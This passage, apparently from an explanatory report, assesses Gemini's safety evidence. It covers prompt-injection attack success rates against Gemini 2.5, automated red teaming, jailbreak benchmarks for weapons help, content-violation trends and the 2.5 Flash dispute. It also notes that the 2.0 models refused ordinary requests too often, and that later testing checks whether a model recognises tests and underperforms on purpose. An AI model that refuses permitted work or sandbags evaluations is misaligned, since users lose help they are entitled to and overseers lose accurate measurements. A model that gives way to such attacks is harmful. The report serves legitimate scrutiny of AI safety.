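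Combining defences worked best. When the researchers added the warning about private information to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this case the warning gave much more protection than the training. The warning also has a drawback, because a user may want Gemini to share private information, for example by sending a passport number to a travel agent.

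It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in many other ways and the comparison does not include a version of 2.5 without this training. Google also generated the training examples with the same three attack methods it used in the test, so a different method might be more successful. The training does not seem to have made Gemini much less useful, since a preview of 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) acknowledges that no model is completely immune and says the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

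### Red teaming since Gemini 2.5

Google says in its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) that it red teams both models and products, including AI agents and systems that use personal information. Its routine safety scores do not include the results of this red teaming. The scores in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, come from automated development evaluations, and Google specifies that they do not come from human evaluation or red teaming.

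Google gives jailbreaks more space in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, where they appear in a section on safeguards against misuse. The section has two main parts. "Coverage Evaluations" deals with cybersecurity and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. "Adversarial Robustness" begins with how Google evaluates the severity of jailbreaks and the model's robustness to them, then covers cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm. Measuring severity as well as success rate is useful because a jailbreak that produces one vague answer is less serious than one that reliably produces detailed instructions. The section has no separate heading for jailbreaks that produce hate speech, harassment or sexual content, although Google's red teams had tested Gemini 1.0 against the company's content policies.

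## Did the models get safer, and can outsiders check?

Google's evidence that Gemini became safer comes mostly from comparing versions with earlier ones. The fullest set of comparisons is in the 2.5 report, where Google compares its 2.0 and 2.5 models with Gemini 1.5. The newer models broke Google's content policies less often when answering in English text, but more often when the prompt included an image. Compared with 1.5, the 2.0 models were less helpful and the 2.5 models were more helpful.

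### Google's comparison with Gemini 1.5

The figures below come from automated development evaluations. Google compared the Flash models with 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro. A negative figure means an improvement for violations, but a decline for tone and helpfulness.

| Model | Violations, English text | Violations, multilingual text | Violations, image prompts | Tone | Helpfulness and instruction following |
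|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | −14.3% | −7.3% | +4.6% | +8.4% | −19.7% |
| 2.0 Flash | −12.7% | −7.8% | +5.2% | +1.5% | −13.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | −8.2% | +1.1% | +6.4% | +7.9% | +13.6% |
| 2.5 Pro | −0.9% | −3.5% | +1.8% | +18.4% | +14.8% |

Google does not say in the report whether these are relative changes or differences in percentage points. For example, if 1.5 Flash had broken the policies in 20% of the English tests, a fall of 12.7 points would leave 2.0 Flash at 7.3%, but a relative fall of 12.7% would leave it at about 17.5%.

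The figures are probably in percentage points. Google describes similar figures in its 2.5 model cards as "absolute" changes. The same report also gives changes in the success of prompt injections, and those are clearly in points, because adding them back to the results for three Flash models gives the same 1.5 Flash baseline each time. If the violation figures are also in points, 1.5 Flash must have broken the policies in at least 14.3% of the English tests, because the rate for 2.0 Flash-Lite was 14.3 points lower. Such a high rate is possible because developers choose many of the prompts to provoke violations.

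The 2.0 models made the largest safety gains on English text but also became less helpful. Some of the gains probably came from refusing more, since a refusal rarely breaks a policy. In 2.5, Google made the models more helpful again and gave up part of the safety gain. By this measure, 2.5 Pro was much more helpful than 1.5 Pro and broke the policies about as often in English.

The clearest weakness is images, where all four models did worse than their 1.5 predecessors, although Google reports no egregious failures. Google had found with version 1.0 that training on text examples did little to make the model safe with images, and these results suggest that its later image training was still less effective than its text training.

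Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, reports that the latest preview had 8.6% fewer text violations than 1.5 Pro and 2.8% fewer image violations. In the June report on 2.5 Pro, text violations in English were down only 0.9%, and image violations were up 1.8%. Google says it updated the text tests between the two publications, but doesn't say this about the image test. The model had also changed, so the smaller improvement on text could reflect a stricter test, a more permissive model or both.

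### Why automated red teaming gave a different answer

Google also reports the absolute rates at which automated red teaming (ART) provoked failures, so readers can see the level as well as the change.

| Type of failure | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| Unhelpful answer | 9.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

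Dangerous-content violations fell by 19.2 points between 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, while violations in the English text test hardly changed. One reason may be that the text test measures compliance with Google's content policies generally, while the ART figure covers only dangerous content. Google reviewed flagged answers from the automated tests by hand and found that the real failures were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative writing. 2.5 Pro could therefore have become much better at withholding dangerous instructions and somewhat worse at declining hateful fiction, with little change in the overall rate.

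The methods also differ. A fixed test puts the same prompts to every model, so 2.5 Pro had little room to improve if 1.5 Pro already handled most of them correctly. An ART attacker adapts to each model, so the attacker's success rate can stay high even against a model that does well on a fixed test. That rate also depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. Google reports neither, nor whether the same attackers tested every model. Attacks developed against an older model would make a newer one look safer than it is, as Google's researchers found when they reused old prompt injections on 2.5.

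The two methods also gave opposite results on whether 2.0 Flash was more helpful than 1.5 Flash. Its helpfulness score fell by 13.2% in the fixed test, but ART found slightly fewer unhelpful answers. Google acknowledged that the 2.0 models refused too often, which supports the fixed test's result. ART's attackers may not have tried many of the ordinary questions that 2.0 refused.

Neither method gives the violation rate in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for prohibited material, and Gemini provides it in a quarter of those cases. A test made up entirely of such requests would show a violation rate of 25%, but the rate across all requests would be one in 4,000. Google would need a representative sample of real conversations to measure the ordinary rate, and it has not published one for this purpose. Even a very low rate could mean many violations a day, because the Gemini app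 had 400 million users in 2025, according to Google.

### What the assurance tests found

The assurance evaluations are better evidence in one respect, because they use held-out prompts, but Google describes the results only in words. It says the 2.5 models had lower violation rates than 1.5 and 2.0 with most types of input, and that those earlier models were a significant improvement on 1.0. This is the only comparison in the report that goes back to the first Gemini models. Google also warns that strict comparisons between generations are difficult because it keeps updating the prompts.

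Violation rates were low overall but relatively high for prompts with images, a weakness that both the assurance tests and the development tests found. Rates were also slightly higher when the model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before its answer, was visible. This may be because the reasoning can include harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer, although Google doesn't say that this is the cause. On child safety, the 2.5 models met or exceeded Google's launch thresholds.

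Google also tested for "ungrounded inferences" about people in pictures. For example, if a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks whether the person is religious, Gemini should decline to guess unless the picture answers the question. The 2.0 and 2.5 models guessed less often than 1.5, but they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than darker skin. Google gives no rates and no explanation for the difference. Training that focused on stereotypes about darker-skinned people could produce this pattern, but so could a flaw in the choice of test images.

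Google gave the findings to the teams that put the models into products, so that they could add protections such as filters. It also gave them to the Responsibility and Safety Council, which, according to the 2.5 Pro preview card, "made release decisions" after reviewing them. The 2.5 report is less clear on this point.

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may contain personal information. In a separate privacy test, Google gave the models the openings of more than 700,000 training documents and checked whether they continued with the original text. The 2.0 and 2.5 models reproduced long passages much less often than earlier models. This comparison is more reliable than most of the others because Google used the same method for Gemini 1.5. Google's detection software found no personal information in the passages that the 2.0 and 2.5 models reproduced.

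### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Flash

In spring 2025, Google reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's policies more often than 2.0 Flash did, with violations up 4.1% for text and 9.6% for prompts with images. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* (Shapiro, 2025), an AI-assisted summary of reporting by the technology news site TechCrunch, quotes a Google spokesperson confirming that the model "performs worse" on both tests. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said that Google gave too little detail about the violations for independent analysts to know whether there was a problem.

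In its own testing, TechCrunch also got 2.5 Flash to write essays in favour of replacing human judges with AI, weakening due process and allowing widespread government surveillance without warrants. These essays are weak evidence that the model was unsafe, because none of the six published policy categories forbids them.

Google's defence, in its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), is that new models answer prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused, and that automated scores vary. The company also checked the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the overwhelming majority were either false positives or "not egregious".

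A false positive is an acceptable answer that the automated judge marked as a violation, while an answer that is "not egregious" may still break a policy. If nearly all the flagged answers were false positives, 2.5 Flash may have been as safe as 2.0 Flash, but if most were mild violations, it was less safe. Google has not published the proportion of each, the number of answers it reviewed or its definition of "egregious".

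False positives could explain the increase only if they were more common for the new model. This is plausible because the judge is unlikely to misread a refusal to write a scene with a racist character, but if the model writes the scene, the judge has to decide whether the character's words amount to hate speech. Google's claim about refusals also has some support, since the preview's score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 30.1%.

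The final version looked worse than the preview. In the June card, Google reports 8.7% more text violations than 2.0 Flash and 12.9% more with images, compared with 4.1% and 9.6% for the preview. Google had revised its tests by then, partly to reduce false positives. If false positives had caused most of the preview's increase, the revision should have reduced it, provided the model stayed the same. But the model had changed, and the preview's figures are the same as before the revision, so it's unclear whether Google retested the preview.

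The technical report, dated nine days before the card, gives different results for the same model. In it, Google compared both 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with 1.5 Flash, so subtracting one result from the other gives the change between 2.0 and 2.5, assuming the figures are in percentage points.

| Change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | Technical report, 17 June (calculated) | Model card, 26 June |
|---|---|---|
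| Text violations | +4.5 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual violations | +8.9 | +1.55 |
| Image violations | +1.2 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +6.4 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | +26.8 | +33.5 |

The figures show the same direction for every change but different sizes. Treating them as relative changes doesn't resolve the differences, which Google has not explained. Readers can reasonably conclude that 2.5 Flash was more helpful and broke the policies more often in Google's automated tests, but nobody outside Google can say by how much.

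The assurance results for 2.5 Flash are more favourable to Google. The evaluators found "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash, including on child safety, but without numbers, "similar" could include a small decline.

### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to conflict with promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, Google had committed to publishing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to being transparent about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April that Google had run development and assurance evaluations before the release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

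Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, criticised the delay and the lack of important safety results, such as those from red teaming. Fortune reported his view that the omissions suggested Google had not finished its safety testing. He said a less worrying explanation was that Google might now be withholding results until a model was available to all its users.

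The card supports the second explanation. In it, Google said that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google published that report in June, so people used a powerful model for nearly three months before they could read the full account of its safety.

Bankston's first explanation is harder to rule out for dangerous capabilities, because the spokesperson mentioned only development and assurance evaluations. By May, Google had added results on dangerous capabilities to the card. Google said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a "critical capability level", the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without further protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels, but it did reach an early-warning threshold for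 helping with cyberattacks. Google does not say whether it learned this before or after the March release.

### From the 2.5 report to Gemini 4 Argon

Google's documents for later models came out sooner. In November 2025, the month it released Gemini 3 Pro, Google published the model card and a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind says the card contains more essential information than earlier cards did. The Gemini 4 Argon model card is dated 13 October 2026, as is *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's post on its approach.

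The documents also changed in form. In the 2.5 report, content policies, safety training, violation rates, privacy and severe risks appear in one chapter of a paper about the whole model family. The Argon report is a separate document devoted to safety and security. It has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation and a section on independent external testing for each of Google's three main misuse risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and manipulation. Other sections cover monitoring accounts after launch, giving trusted users special access, and checking whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

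This is much more information about severe risks than Google gave for 2.5, but it is less convenient for tracking ordinary content violations from one generation to the next. Hate speech, harassment, sexual content and over-refusal do not appear in any heading in the first 90 pages, although Google may discuss them under broader headings. For some models, including 3.1 Pro, Google puts the automated content scores in the model card. To see a trend, a reader would have to compare separate cards, and the tests may have changed between models.

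More documentation alone would not let outsiders verify the results. The Stanford transparency report in which Google declined to name its largest datasets relies on the company's own answers, so it measures disclosure rather than Gemini's behavior. To check Google's violation rates, researchers would need its prompts, its automated judges and the model versions it tested. Google could give the prompts to an independent tester in confidence instead of publishing them, which would keep them out of training.

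### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can also write their own tests. The security company Gray Swan does this in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for many companies' models. For two of its benchmarks, it uses jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in a single message and others over a longer conversation. It reports the chance that one attempt will get past a model's safeguards. These were the results for three models in November 2026:

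| Model | Developer | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Attempts against Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about four times as often as attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra for chemical weapons, and about twice as often for biological weapons. The difference could matter more if an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts at the chemical weapons rates would succeed at least once about 69% of the time against Neon and 25% against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because if one jailbreak fails, similar ones may fail too, so these figures only illustrate how small risks can accumulate.

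Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Human attackers may find weaknesses that Google's automated red teaming misses. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. As with Google's assurance tests, readers have to trust the organisation that ran the tests. But Gray Swan runs the same benchmarks on competing models, so readers can compare models, which Google's internal scores don't allow.

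These benchmarks do not measure how often Gemini produces hate speech or refuses harmless questions, and a model could score well on them by refusing anything related to chemistry. They also cannot show whether Gemini improved between 1.0 and 2.5. The closest outside evidence on refusals is Shapiro's report that 2.5 Flash was significantly less likely than 2.0 Flash to refuse requests in SpeechMap, a test of how models respond to controversial prompts. This agrees with Google's claim that it reduced refusals, but controversial political requests are only a small part of what people ask Gemini.

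Gray Swan had also tested versions called Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Carbon by mid-November. In late November, Google DeepMind's model card index included a card for Argon but none under the names Neon, Hydrogen or Carbon. Google may have described these models in another document, but someone who started from the index would have found no Google safety results under those names to compare with Gray Swan's.
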